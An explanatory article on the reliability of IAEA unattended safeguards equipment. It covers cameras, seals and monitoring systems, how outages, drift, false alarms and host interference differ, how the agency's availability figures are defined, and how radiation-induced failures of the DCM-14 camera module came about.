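# Reliability, outages and false alarms of IAEA unattended safeguards equipment

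## What unattended safeguards equipment does and how it can fail

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards in 192 states. Madden (2026), an IAEA evaluator writing in *Viewpoint*, defines safeguards as technical measures to verify that nuclear material in peaceful activities does not end up in nuclear weapons. Inspectors cannot stay at nuclear facilities, so between visits the agency relies on cameras, seals and radiation detectors left in place. This equipment has to work for months with no IAEA staff nearby, often in rooms too radioactive for people to enter.

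Inspectors work from a declared inventory, the state's own account of the nuclear material it holds. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) describes the process under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind, which covers all of a country's nuclear material. The state sends an initial report, inspectors verify it, and the state then reports changes while inspectors continue verifying. At a reactor, the inventory is mostly a list of fuel assemblies, each with its number and position. At a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, it is a set of weights and compositions.

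The IAEA reports that it carried out 3,136 field verifications at 1,367 facilities and other locations in 2023, an average of a little over two per location. Inspectors go more often to places with plutonium or highly enriched uranium than to places with less sensitive material, but even a frequently inspected site spends most of the year without an inspector in the building.

An inspector's counts of the fuel in a storage pond in January and April could both match the operator's list even if someone had taken fuel out in February, extracted plutonium from it and put dummies in its place. The inspector could measure every item again at each visit, but this is slow. The alternative is to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nobody has moved or altered the verified material since the last check. Seals, barriers and cameras, together called containment and surveillance,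 preserve that record between inspections.

Richter, in *Containment and Surveillance*, reads the agreement between the IAEA, the European Commission and Europe's non-nuclear-weapon states as making material accounting the fundamental measure, with containment and surveillance auxiliary to it. Richter adds that much of the world's nuclear material now sits in shielded piping or in thick-walled casks that nobody intends to open for a periodic stocktaking, so in practice safeguards on that material rely much more on seals and camera records.

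### One pond over three months

A spent fuel pond at a CANDU plant shows how different types of unattended equipment work together. CANDU is a Canadian heavy-water reactor design that refuels while it runs. Operators replace fuel bundles several times a day, so used bundles keep arriving in the pond between inspections. The set-up described below is a plausible one, based on the equipment in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016), an article in the IAEA's magazine.

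On the first day, an inspector checks the fuel already in the pond against the operator's list, makes sure the cameras are working, closes the seals and leaves. The next visit is three months later. Richter defines reliability as functioning without failure throughout an inspector's absence.

The cameras overlook the pond and the routes out of it. Each takes a still picture at a set interval, from one second to ten minutes or more, because stills use less battery than film and are easier to review. The right interval depends on how quickly somebody could remove material. Spent fuel is so radioactive that it leaves a pond in a heavy shielded cask, lifted by a crane. If that job takes two hours, a camera set to ten minutes takes about a dozen pictures of it. In an enrichment plant, where activity can finish sooner, the cameras record more often. Over 90 days the ten-minute camera takes about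 13,000 pictures, and review software picks out the ones with movement for an inspector. Richter reports that recording only when the scene changes can cut the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20, which could leave as few as about 650.

The IAEA puts seals on things that should stay shut, such as a hatch, a container of older fuel or the cabinet that houses its own recorder. The common metal cap seal has unique markings on its inner surfaces. An inspector takes it off at the next visit and sends it to headquarters, where staff compare the markings with the ones on file. It needs no power, so a blackout does not affect it, but a broken seal shows only that somebody opened it at some point in the three months between visits. An electronic seal sends pulses of light round a loop of optical fibre and logs the date, time and duration of every opening. The IAEA can therefore let the operator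 open and close it for ordinary work, then compare the log with what the operator declared.

Because cameras do not register radiation, the IAEA also installs unattended monitoring systems, which are detectors and other sensors that automatically record radiation, temperature, flow and similar quantities. At the CANDU plant, one such system uses the neutron and gamma radiation from fuel bundles to track and count them as they move from the reactor core to the pond. According to Fournier, a typical plant of this type has around 20 sensors. Inspectors review the sensor data alongside the camera images, which help them find out what caused a jump in radiation. After the fuel has cooled for about five years, the operator moves it to dry storage nearby, with a portable neutron detector on the cask to show that nobody has altered the contents on the way. The detector's battery lasts up to eight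 weeks, which is long enough for a journey of a few kilometres but shorter than a full inspection interval.

All these devices can store their data on site for an inspector to collect, and many can also transmit it. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a yearly report by the Director General, uses "remote data transmission" to mean the collection of data at headquarters or a regional office from unattended systems in facilities. This saves inspectors the work of fetching data and gives early warning when a system's performance is deteriorating. Early warning can greatly shorten gaps in the record. If a camera fails on day 4 and nobody learns of it until the inspector returns on day 90, 86 days of the record are missing. If headquarters in Vienna notices the next morning that the data has stopped, and a technician arrives within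 two weeks, the gap is about 15 days.

In April the inspector compares the pictures, the seals and the bundle count with the plant's declared operations. If they agree, January's result remains valid for the older fuel, and the inspector only needs to check what has changed since.

### How much equipment there is

The number of cameras has hardly changed in years. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019* gives 1,425 at the end of 2019, and the IAEA counted 1,376 in 2023. A video at the agency's safeguards symposium gave the 2025 figure as "nearly 1,400", according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

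Fournier reported more than 23,000 installed seals in 2016. The later totals, 26,000 in 2023 and over 24,000 in 2025, count seals that inspectors verified during the year, so the three numbers do not show a trend.

There are fewer public counts of unattended monitoring systems and remotely connected facilities. In 2016 the head of the IAEA's unattended monitoring team put the number at around 160 systems, with 700 detectors and sensors, in more than 40 countries. The article reporting these figures also mentions 400 radiation and other sensors, without explaining the difference. In 2023 the agency monitored 165 facilities by remote data transmission, about an eighth of the locations under safeguards, though many of the rest hold little material. The list has since grown to include the light-water reactors of the United Arab Emirates, where the IAEA approved routine remote transmission in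 the year to June 2025. By then its register of safeguards assets, from field instruments to laboratory and computer equipment, listed about 55,600 items that had cost over €259 million.

### Five events that look alike from headquarters

With that many devices in the field, at least one is usually out of order. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond Access* (2026) argues that the real test of the system comes when inspectors cannot reach a site or the equipment there stops transmitting. Staff in Vienna may know very little at that point. If a camera stops sending pictures, it may have failed, it may still be recording normally but have a broken modem, or someone may have cut its cable. These causes have very different consequences for continuity of knowledge.

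In a recording outage the equipment records nothing usable. The power may stay off for longer than the battery lasts, the storage may fill up, or the lights in the pond hall may fail, leaving the camera to record only black frames. For that period the IAEA loses continuity of knowledge over anything that only that device was covering. If the camera over the pond fails but the only way out is a hatch with an intact seal on it, the fuel is still accounted for. This is one reason the IAEA builds in redundancy. It credits redundancy and preventive maintenance for availability above 99.9 per cent.

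A transmission outage does much less harm. The link is down, but the camera and its local memory are working, so the record exists and continuity of knowledge is intact. The IAEA loses timeliness, because staff cannot know that the record is complete until someone restores the link or collects the data by hand. If the local storage fills before then, the transmission outage becomes a recording outage, and staff in Vienna will not see when that happens.

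Drift is hard to notice because it leaves no gap in the record. The sensor keeps reporting on schedule while its readings gradually become less accurate. Suppose a detector counts a bundle whenever the signal exceeds half its normal strength, and loses one per cent of its remaining sensitivity each day. After 69 days an ordinary bundle no longer registers, so the last three weeks of a 90-day record show too few bundles. In instruments that calculate a quantity, drift biases the result. The IAEA's online enrichment monitor measures the uranium-235 in a pipe with a gamma detector, works out the total uranium gas from pressure and temperature, and divides the first figure by the second. If the pressure sensor drifts two per cent low, gas at 5.0 per cent enrichment reads as 5.1. Drift weakens continuity of knowledge from an unknown date, so the inspector has to go back to the last reading that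 a camera, an operator's log or a fresh calibration can confirm.

Drift of that kind can also set off a false alarm, which is an alert with no tampering or undeclared activity behind it. So can a worker knocking the fibre of an electronic seal, or a change in lighting that the software registers as movement. The record remains complete, so continuity of knowledge is preserved, but inspectors have to investigate the alert. They can call it false only after that investigation, and if they cannot establish the cause, the doubt about the material remains.

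The last possibility is deliberate interference by the host, meaning the state or the operator. Sometimes the interference is open. According to Georgia Tech, Iran announced on 28 June 2025 that it had ended its cooperation with the IAEA, and it removed monitoring devices, including cameras, from its centrifuge halls. *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026), a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent, reports that the agency was still trying to hold Iran to account over safeguards more than a year later. The IAEA can classify such a case without forensic work. Covert interference is harder to identify because the host can imitate each of the innocent events. Cutting a cable looks like a transmission outage, and cutting the power looks like a recording outage. An hour-long outage leaves the IAEA equally ignorant of what happened to the material whether the host caused it or a fuse blew.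 But a deliberate outage is also evidence about the host, and it affects whether the agency can trust the other devices in the same room.

### Why a gap is not evidence of diversion

Diversion means taking nuclear material out of its declared peaceful use, towards a weapon. According to Richter, containment and surveillance register anomalies while inspectors are away, such as an opened container or an unexplained movement, and can only indicate a possible diversion. A gap in the record is even less informative because it shows no movement of any kind, but it removes the IAEA's grounds for saying that the material stayed where it was. Inspectors can often resolve the doubt by counting or measuring the material again, and if everything is there, the gap was harmless.

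A gap in a camera's record should raise suspicion at least a little, because a state planning to steal fuel has every reason to disable the camera first. How much suspicion is justified depends on how often cameras of that type fail in honest facilities and on what else happened at the time. A failure in a quiet month is most likely an ordinary equipment fault. A failure on a night when the crane is running and a seal on the same route is open is more suspicious, mainly because of the crane and the seal.

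The IAEA's usual annual conclusion for a state is that it "found no indication of the diversion of declared nuclear material", which it can write only if it was able to carry out the necessary checks. When it was not, it reports the lack of access instead. A text for the Board of Governors of the IAEA (2026), the body of member states that oversees the agency's work, deals with the enriched uranium in Iran that inspectors had been unable to verify for nearly a year. It cites the Director General's finding that this lack of access is "a matter of proliferation concern" and of compliance with Iran's safeguards agreement. The finding concerns what inspectors could not check, and they can establish whether any of the uranium has moved only by gaining access to it.

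## Measuring reliability: what the IAEA's figures count

The reliability figures that the IAEA and its staff have published since the 1980s do not all measure the same thing, which makes them harder to use in judging whether a camera failure is suspicious. They rose from 95.7 per cent in 1986 to above 99 per cent in 2021 and above 99.9 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure is compatible with either about six or about five hundred camera failures a year.

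### Pictures or days

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use, which can be measured in different units. In *An Analysis of IAEA Surveillance Camera Reliability*, Hooper and Kerr (1984) compared two units for the film cameras of the time, running time before failure and number of frames taken, and found frames more useful. This is probably because a film camera wears when its shutter opens and the film advances. If a camera lasts 100,000 frames on average, it runs for just under a year at one picture every five minutes and for almost four years at one every 20 minutes. Measured in days, the same camera would look four times as reliable at the second setting.

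The agency's main surveillance system in those years was the Twin Minolta, a pair of 8-mm film cameras in one console. Gartner, Heaysman and colleagues (1987), in *Transition to CCTV surveillance for safeguards*, put its reliability in 1986 at 95.7 per cent, counting human failures, which were presumably mistakes in loading, setting or servicing the cameras. Their abstract gives no number of frames or days for this percentage.

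Film cameras were going out of production, so the IAEA moved to video. Gartner and Dawes (1990), in *The modular integrated video system (MIVS)*, compared the Twin Minolta film system with its replacement, which had one television camera and two tape recorders. They gave the film system a reliability of 98 per cent over 7,000 pictures and the video system more than 98 per cent over 26,000. These figures cover different lengths of time. At five-minute intervals, 7,000 pictures last 24 days and 26,000 last 90. If the film system's failure rate stayed constant, its reliability over 26,000 pictures would be 93 per cent. On these figures, the video system had less than a third of the film system's risk of failing in a three-month inspection interval.

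The video figure comes from a 1988 test in which the IAEA and Sandia National Laboratories, the US laboratory that designed the system, ran ten units for five months. The units recorded over three million pictures, as many as the system would take in about 115 inspection intervals. Failure meant losing two successive pictures. The two recorders took turns, so if one stopped working, the other still saved a picture every ten minutes and this did not count as a failure. No system failed by that definition during the test. Gartner and Dawes state the published "over 98 per cent" at 90 per cent confidence. With no failures in three million pictures, the highest reliability the test can support at that confidence is almost exactly 98.0 per cent over 26,000 pictures, so the figure does not mean that 2 per cent of systems failed. A longer test with no failures would have produced a higher number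 for the same equipment.

That calculation assumes a constant failure rate, as Hooper and Kerr did for the film cameras. For tape recorders, however, Dawes (1989) found significantly different failure rates at different stages of a recorder's life, so a single average doesn't describe new or old recorders well. The study, *Video Tape Recorder Reliability Requirements for the Modular Integrated Video System (MIVS)*, analysed 14 million pictures from more than 165 recorders. The IAEA used the data to set a two-year replacement interval.

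Counting pictures is also practical because engineers can speed up the camera and fit years of use into a few months. But faults that depend on elapsed time, heat or radiation will not appear any sooner. Digital cameras have no film or tape to wear out, so time is usually the better unit for them.

### The figures since 2020

The IAEA reported that the reliability of its digital surveillance, assay systems (instruments that measure nuclear material without damaging it), unattended monitoring systems and electronic seals exceeded a target of 99 per cent availability in the year to June 2021. It reported that the same group of equipment met a target of 99.9 per cent in the year to June 2024 and exceeded 99.9 per cent the following year. No later figure seems to be public, although the Board of Governors had the next Safeguards Implementation Report before it in June 2026, as shown by Australia's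 statement, *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), from the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna.

The tighter target allows a tenth as many failures. The IAEA published thresholds, not measured values, so the change does not show that the equipment became ten times more reliable. Equipment that ran at 99.95 per cent throughout would have satisfied all three statements.

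With the latest figure, the IAEA also published a definition in a footnote:

availability = 1 − (system failures ÷ total number of system uses)

Engineers normally use "availability" for the share of time that equipment is working, but the IAEA's formula doesn't include time. As written, it counts a camera that fails for an hour the same as one that fails for 86 days, although the second leaves a far larger gap in the record. In 2021, the agency beat its target even though COVID-19 travel restrictions had disrupted scheduled repairs and preventive maintenance. If the IAEA used the same formula that year, skipped maintenance could have lowered the figure by causing extra failures, but slower repairs would not have changed it.

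### What counts as a use

The IAEA does not define a "use" in the footnote or the passage it belongs to. For some of the equipment, the meaning is fairly obvious. An inspector who takes a handheld gamma detector to a storage pond, measures the fuel and packs the detector away has used it once. But a camera that runs all year has no natural point where one use ends and the next begins.

The number of failures implied by an availability figure depends heavily on what counts as a use. The IAEA maintains roughly 1,400 cameras. If 1,400 cameras have an availability of exactly 99.9 per cent and a use is a three-month inspection interval, they have 5,600 uses and about 6 failures a year, or one failure per camera every 250 years on average. If a use is a day, they have 511,000 uses and 511 failures a year, or one failure per camera every 2.7 years on average.

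No camera test has demonstrated anything close to 250 years between failures. So either the IAEA counts uses shorter than three months, or its "system" includes backups, and a camera failure does not count as a system failure if another camera still covers the scene. The second explanation fits the IAEA's statement that redundancy accounts for the high figure. If so, the figure is a poor measure of how often an individual camera breaks.

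Pooling different types of equipment into one figure can also hide a type that misses the target. If cameras had 5 failures in 1,000 uses and electronic seals had none in 9,000, the cameras' availability would be 99.5 per cent, which misses the target, but the pooled figure would be 99.95 per cent, which meets it. The published figure could just as easily hide the opposite case, in which good cameras offset poor seals.

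"Failure" is also undefined, so it is unclear whether the IAEA counts only faults in the device itself or also data lost to power cuts and inspectors' mistakes. The agency has long made such distinctions internally. *Testing New Surveillance Equipment for Safeguards Applications*, by Fortakov, Gaertner and colleagues, described a test database for the first digital cameras, with a uniform definition of failure and categories that separated equipment faults from failures with other causes. In 2019, the IAEA introduced new software for managing equipment incidents, with a knowledge base for solving problems. It could very likely publish failures by device and cause, but so far it has published only one pooled threshold a year.

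The 1986 and 2025 figures therefore cannot be compared directly. Taken at face value, the share of failures fell from 4.3 per cent to below 0.1 per cent, a 43-fold improvement. But if a "use" meant one load of film in 1986, which lasted 25 days at five-minute intervals, and one day in 2025, the 1986 rate is about 0.18 per cent a day and the improvement is less than twofold. Other assumptions would give different results. The 1986 figure also covers a single type of system and includes human mistakes, while the 2025 figure combines four kinds of equipment and may exclude them.

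### Failure rate, repair time and time-based availability

Standard reliability measures avoid most of this trouble because they have time in them. Four formulas are enough for safeguards equipment:

- failure rate (λ) = number of failures ÷ total operating time
- mean time between failures = 1 ÷ λ
- chance of running for a time t without failing = e^(−λt)
- time-based availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean repair time)

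The second and third hold only if the failure rate is constant. Repair time runs from failure until the device works again, so it includes the days before anyone notices, the wait for permission to enter the site and the journey there. For an unattended camera, these delays can easily last longer than the repair itself.

In the 1990s, for example, the IAEA field-tested digital cameras before approving them for inspections. *Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment*, by Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues, reports one failure in 170 unit-months, where a unit-month is one camera running for one month. The failure occurred in 1997, when a camera's data became corrupted. The suspected cause was bad grounding between the camera and its server.

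One failure in 170 months is a rate of 0.0059 failures a month, or a mean time between failures of 170 months (about 14 years). This means that a large group of these cameras, none of them yet worn out, would have one failure for every 170 months of combined running. It does not mean that a camera lasts 14 years. The chance that one camera gets through a three-month inspection interval without failing is e^(−3/170), or about 98.25 per cent.

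The same camera looks quite different depending on the measure:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| IAEA formula, if a use is three months | 98.2% |
| IAEA formula, if a use is one day | 99.98% |
| Share of time working, if nobody notices a failure until the next quarterly visit | 99.1% |
| Share of time working, if a technician restores the camera 15 days after it fails | 99.7% |

The third row assumes that failures occur, on average, halfway through the interval, which leaves a gap of 45 days. Under the IAEA's formula, this camera would easily meet the 99.9 per cent target if a use is a day, but would miss it by a wide margin if a use is three months. To work 99.9 per cent of the time, it would have to be back in service about five days after each failure.

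### How much one failure can show

The 170 months came from a test meant only to set a lower limit on the mean time between failures for each type of camera. Fortakov and colleagues explain that the IAEA wanted at least 150 unit-months per type, enough to set that limit with acceptable confidence. If a camera type ran for 150 unit-months with no failures, the IAEA could be 95 per cent confident that its mean time between failures was above 50 months.

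With one failure in 170 unit-months, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean runs from roughly 30 to 6,700 months. If the true mean were 30 months, the test should have produced five or six failures, and the chance of seeing one or none would have been 1 in 40. If it were 6,700 months, the chance of seeing any failure would also have been 1 in 40. The result is consistent with any mean between these two. A single camera's chance of surviving three months could be anywhere from 90.6 to 99.96 per cent. A fleet of 1,400 cameras could have anywhere from two or three failures a year to about 550, an even wider range than the undefined "use" leaves.

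This interval accounts only for random sampling variation. It assumes that the test sites resembled the places where the cameras would later work, but they did not. After the IAEA approved the cameras in July 1998, they failed repeatedly, mainly because of neutron radiation, which the specifications had not covered.

Testing before approval could hardly confirm such high reliability. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a camera has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving three months, the IAEA would need about 9,000 unit-months without a failure. Twenty cameras would take more than 37 years to accumulate that, while the 1,400 already in the field take less than seven months. The agency's operating record is therefore the only realistic source for a figure this high, and it would be much more informative if the IAEA published the number of failures and the running time for each type of device.

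### Pairs of cameras and shared causes

According to an early article in the *IAEA Bulletin* (volume 19), if an instrument with no duplicate fails, the IAEA may have to re-establish the physical inventory. The usual remedy is to install two devices and accept the record if either one works.

If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is the single chance multiplied by itself:

chance that both fail = q²

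Here q is the chance that one camera fails during the interval. For the camera in the field test, q is 1.75 per cent over three months, so both cameras in a pair fail in about 0.03 per cent of intervals, and at least one keeps running in the other 99.97 per cent. If the IAEA counts a pair as one system, it could therefore exceed 99.9 per cent with ordinary cameras, even counting three-month uses. At the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, where q is 9.4 per cent, a pair reaches only 99.1 per cent.

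Quick repairs help a pair of cameras more than a single camera. The 0.03 per cent figure assumes that a failed camera stays out of service until the inspector arrives, so the other camera has up to three months in which it could also fail. If a technician replaces the first camera within 15 days, the chance of both being down at once falls to about 0.01 per cent. Hooper and Kerr had already looked at how the repair time of individual cameras affects the reliability of a whole system. A related problem arose in the 1988 video test, when one recorder stopped working for a comparatively long period and left the system without a backup, although the system itself had not failed. Laszlo and Goldman (1989), who treated the system as two recorders working in parallel in *Reliability Analysis of the Modular Integrated System*, had to estimate the effect on its reliability separately.

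Multiplying the two chances is valid only if the failures are independent, and two cameras in the same room seldom are. They may share a power supply, a light source, a software version and a dose of radiation. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several devices together, and engineers often estimate its effect by assuming that some fraction β of each device's failures will also take out the other:

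chance that both fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers two separate failures in the same interval. With q still at 1.75 per cent, if one failure in ten has a shared cause, the chance of losing both cameras rises more than sixfold, from 0.03 per cent to 0.20 per cent, and the pair drops below 99.9 per cent. Even if only one failure in 50 has a shared cause, the risk doubles. A third identical camera would only reduce the 0.20 per cent to about 0.175, because all three would still be exposed to the same shared causes.

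The video system of 1990 had two recorders to protect against a jammed tape, because recorders had been the least reliable part of earlier television systems. But both depended on the same camera, control module and power supply, with a backup battery that lasted at least three hours, so a longer power cut could stop both at once. Ten units at IAEA headquarters took three million pictures without a failure, which is good evidence that the recorders were reliable. It is weaker evidence about the effect of power cuts, which are rarer at headquarters than at some of the facilities the agency inspects.

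The best backup for a camera is often a different kind of device, such as a metal seal on the only hatch out of the room, because hardly anything that stops the camera from recording a usable picture will also open the seal.

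## Testing equipment against radiation, heat and humidity

Qualification also helps guard against losing every camera in a room at once. It means showing, before installation, that a device works in the conditions it will meet. The IAEA's *Equipment Qualification for Nuclear Installations*, a guide for the nuclear industry, lists preventing common-cause failures as one objective of qualification. But testers can only cover the conditions that somebody has listed, and the IAEA did not list neutrons for its first standard digital camera.

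### How each stress damages electronics

A digital camera stores its pictures, clock and settings in memory chips as bits, each a 0 or 1 that depends on a small electric charge. Neutrons carry no charge, so most pass through a chip without effect, but occasionally one hits an atomic nucleus and the reaction releases charged particles. If these deposit more than a critical amount of charge in a memory cell, the bit flips, as Arlt, Henschel and colleagues (2000) explain in *Neutron irradiation test of a DCM 14 C Version 2.9. Final results*. This flip, called a single event upset, does no lasting harm to the chip but leaves the camera with a wrong value. If the bit belongs to a picture, one dot changes shade and nobody notices. If it belongs to the clock, later pictures carry the wrong date, and if it belongs to the program, the camera may stop.

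Upsets arrive at random, and their average number is simple to estimate:

expected upsets = neutron flux × sensitivity of the chip × time

Flux is the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre per second. This process causes no wear, so the camera is as likely to fail after a restart as it was before. Neutrons also cause some permanent damage by knocking atoms out of place in the silicon. In an image sensor, this leaves pixels that always look bright, and the picture gradually loses contrast.

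Most gamma-ray damage builds up with the total absorbed dose, which engineers measure in grays (one gray is 100 rads). According to *Radiation*, a technical summary, gamma rays increase leakage current in components and shift their gain and reference voltages, usually late in a part's life and with a gradual decline before it fails completely. The IAEA put the gamma dose rate inside one reactor's containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor, at 0.154 grays an hour, or about 1,350 grays a year. A camera could pass a three-month trial there and still fail in its third year.

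Heat speeds up the chemical changes that age batteries, capacitors and chips. The usual estimate is the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration = e^[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ and T₂ are the lower and higher temperatures in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy the ageing reaction needs to start. With E at 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for electronics, a part ages about five times as fast at 55°C as at 35°C. IAEA cameras sit in sealed, tamper-indicating housings that trap their heat, so the electronics run hotter than the room.

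Moist air does the most harm when water condenses. In a hall at 35°C and 65 per cent relative humidity, water forms on any surface cooler than about 27°C. If a technician brings in a camera from a storeroom at 20°C and opens it straight away, its lens and circuit boards will get wet. The water blurs the picture, lets current leak between tracks on the boards and starts to corrode them.

Poor mains power causes several faults. A dip lasting a fraction of a second can reset a processor. A surge from lightning can burn out components, and bursts of very short spikes, often from motors and relays switching nearby, can corrupt signals. A backup battery keeps the camera running during a power cut, but spikes can still reach the electronics through the mains connection.

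### The tests before approval

The IAEA shares its basic tests with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority. Their joint *Common Qualification Test Criteria for New Safeguards Equipment* came out in 1999. Pepper and colleagues describe four series of tests in it (operational, thermal and humidity, mechanical, and electromagnetic), none of which covered radiation.

A new device also goes through acceptance, field and usability testing. In acceptance testing, the IAEA checks whether the device meets the agency's written requirements. In field testing, staff watch it work in a real facility, where conditions are less favourable than in a laboratory. Usability testing shows where inspectors have trouble or make mistakes. The IAEA then decides whether to approve the device for inspections, based partly on whether the agency needs it and how well it fits with the agency's standard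 equipment.

Acceptance testing cannot reveal a missing requirement. If the specification doesn't mention neutrons, a camera that neutrons disable will still pass. Field testing can reveal the omission, but only at a site with the relevant conditions. Fortakov and colleagues describe a field-testing policy from October 1995 that did not specify which sites were representative.

The IAEA also encouraged manufacturers to seek certification under ISO 9000, a family of quality-management standards that requires detailed records of development and testing. In 2001, many designers of safeguards equipment were not certified. Certification would not have helped much with neutrons, because a company can keep complete records while working to an incomplete specification.

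### The DCM-14 failures

Germany's support programme for the IAEA developed the DCM-14, a digital camera module. It digitises a video camera's picture, compresses it, adds a code for detecting alterations, and stores it. The IAEA based five surveillance systems on this module, from a single self-contained camera to networks with a central server, so a flaw in the module would affect all five.

Testers found and corrected several operational problems between 1996 and 1998. The IAEA approved the digital systems in July 1998 and began installing them soon afterwards. Over the following year, cameras occasionally failed, and each time the dates and times on pictures changed and the camera lost its internal settings. An inspector cannot use a picture with the wrong date to show that fuel was in a pond on a particular night, and a camera without its settings may no longer record at the right interval.

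The equipment's designer suspected an oscillator circuit, which was reasonable because an electronic clock keeps time by counting an oscillator's pulses. New firmware, the software built into the camera, addressed the supposed fault in December 1999, and the IAEA expected the failures to stop once every unit had it. But from March to June 2000, upgraded cameras failed with the same symptoms.

The months without failures in between were weak evidence that the fix had worked. Pepper and colleagues do not report how often the cameras failed, but if the whole group had averaged one failure every two months, three months without any would happen by chance 22 per cent of the time. The IAEA would have needed six months without a failure to bring that chance down to 5 per cent.

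In June and July 2000 an IAEA team collected data on the failures and tested cameras with magnetic pulses and under extreme electrical and communication conditions. None of the tests reproduced the symptoms. In August the agency called in the designer and the manufacturer. That month the Fraunhofer Institute in Germany bombarded a DCM-14 with neutrons and reproduced the full range of symptoms. The IAEA's later tests at its Seibersdorf laboratories, near Vienna, also indicated that neutrons were the cause.

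The evidence that single event upsets caused the camera failures is strong. Only the neutron tests produced any of the symptoms, and they produced all of them. Arlt and colleagues also report that the failing cameras were in containment buildings, where there are neutrons. The irradiation did not establish the cause of each failure in the field, since another disturbance could also have corrupted a camera's memory.

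Nobody could have found the fault by leaving a camera running on a bench, because too few neutrons would have hit it. The IAEA later estimated the neutron dose rate in the containment building at 30 millisieverts an hour (the sievert measures dose by its effect on the body). On standard conversion factors, this means at least 80 million neutrons an hour through each square centimetre. At sea level, cosmic rays produce about 20 an hour through the same area. If the failure rate were proportional to the neutron flux, a camera that failed twice a year in the containment building would fail about once in two million years on the bench. Neutrons from cosmic rays are more energetic and flip bits more easily, but not nearly enough to make up for that difference.

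Testers blamed bad grounding for the only failure in the 170 unit-months of field testing, but it may have been the first neutron upset, although nobody seems to have established this.

### Why the specification omitted radiation

The IAEA had tried to describe the cameras' working conditions comprehensively, but its specifications and environmental test criteria did not mention radiation, so the developer did not design for it. Pepper and colleagues attributed this to inadequate work on the technical requirements. Experience with older equipment probably contributed, because film cameras had no digital memory that neutrons could corrupt.

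Low-power design probably also made the new cameras more sensitive to radiation. The IAEA wanted equipment that could keep running on a battery, so designers minimized power consumption. Chips that run at low voltage generally hold less charge per bit, so a smaller disturbance will flip a bit.

The IAEA made the problem worse during 2000 by installing cameras in places with high neutron dose rates without checking that the equipment's specifications suited those conditions. The specifications did not cover radiation, which should have been reason enough to measure radiation levels at the site or test a camera first.

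### The Wyle tests

The IAEA still did not know what else the cameras could withstand. The US Support Programme, which provides the agency with American money and expertise, paid Wyle Laboratories, an independent company in Huntsville, Alabama, to test two server systems and six cameras. Wyle completed the tests in 2001. The IAEA set the criteria for passing and supplied the expected conditions, and Wyle chose the test methods.

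The IAEA expected temperatures of up to 55°C, relative humidity of up to 95 per cent and only background radiation outside the containment building. Inside, it expected temperatures of up to 50°C, relative humidity of up to 65 per cent and the gamma and neutron dose rates given above. Wyle generally increased each stress in steps until the equipment failed or the test reached a set limit.

| Stress | Test | Result |
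|---|---|---|
| Humidity | Three cycles, up to 65°C and 95% humidity | Worked fully, even with condensation |
| Temperature | Steps of 10°C up and down from 25°C | No lost data from −40°C to 55°C |
| Power interruptions | From 20 milliseconds to 1 second | Worked throughout |
| Lightning surges | From 1,000 to 2,000 volts | Worked throughout |
| Fast voltage spikes | Planned range of 1,000 to 2,000 volts | Worked at 750 volts, failed at 900 |
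| Static discharge | Up to 8,000 volts by contact | Worked throughout |
| Gamma rays | Rising dose rate, camera only | Worked at 50 grays an hour; permanent errors above that |
| Fast neutrons | Rising flux from a reactor, camera only | Upsets at 3.3 million per cm²; stopped working at 33 million |
| Handling | 15-centimetre drops, simulated transport impacts | Survived |

Pepper and colleagues conclude that the system suited its intended environment except for gamma rays, fast neutrons and slow ("thermal") neutrons. They class electromagnetic compatibility as no significant technical risk, which seems generous. In the test for fast voltage spikes, the equipment failed at 900 volts, below the level where Wyle had planned to start. Nobody had specified how large the spikes at real sites would be, so the test could not show whether 750 volts was enough. The temperature test's 55°C was the same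 as the expected peak, so the result left no margin for a hotter room.

The published gamma results do not show how many years the camera would have lasted in the containment building, because slow gamma damage depends on the total dose, and the results do not give the total at which the camera failed. The test's dose rate of 50 grays an hour is about 325 times the rate in the building, so one hour at that rate delivers about the same dose as two weeks there. Wyle had set an upper limit of 16,000 grays for the test, equal to about 12 years in the building.

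Fraunhofer's *Nuclear Effects in Electronics and Optics* lists cobalt-60 gamma sources that deliver up to one gray per second, enough to reach 16,000 grays in under four and a half hours. It also lists a facility for low dose rates, which is useful because some components suffer more damage when the same dose arrives slowly, so a quick test can make them look tougher than they are. When Pepper and colleagues wrote, other facilities were planning or running further tests at lower dose rates.

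The neutron figures have no unit of time. They are probably per second, because otherwise a camera in the containment building would have received enough neutrons to make it fail in less than half an hour, and the real cameras ran for much longer. If so, the flux that first caused upsets was up to 150 times the flux in the building. Upsets could still happen there, because a lower flux only makes them less frequent and an unattended camera runs for months.

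Most of the tests applied one stress at a time. The IAEA's qualification guide recommends considering combined stresses, such as radiation with heat or humidity, because they can do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. In the results that Pepper and colleagues selected for publication, heat and humidity were the only stresses applied together.

A camera that saves every picture can still produce poor ones. DIN's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025), a standard for ordinary security cameras, includes tests of image quality at set temperatures and humidities. Safeguards cameras need the same tests because inspectors have to recognise a fuel cask in the picture.

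### Four remedies and their costs

Pepper and colleagues give four ways to deal with the radiation problem and call none of them optimal. The IAEA could move the electronics out of the containment building, replace the circuits with radiation-hardened ones, shield the camera, or redesign the hardware and software so that they keep working through many upsets.

Moving the electronics away from the radiation protects them from both neutrons and gamma rays. *Standoff Video Surveillance for High Radiation Applications*, by Baldwin, Sweatt and Thomas, goes further and argues against putting costly safeguards cameras in high-radiation areas at all. The drawback is a longer path between the scene and the recorder. If a cable carries the picture before the electronics have added the authentication code, the IAEA must also protect the cable against tampering.

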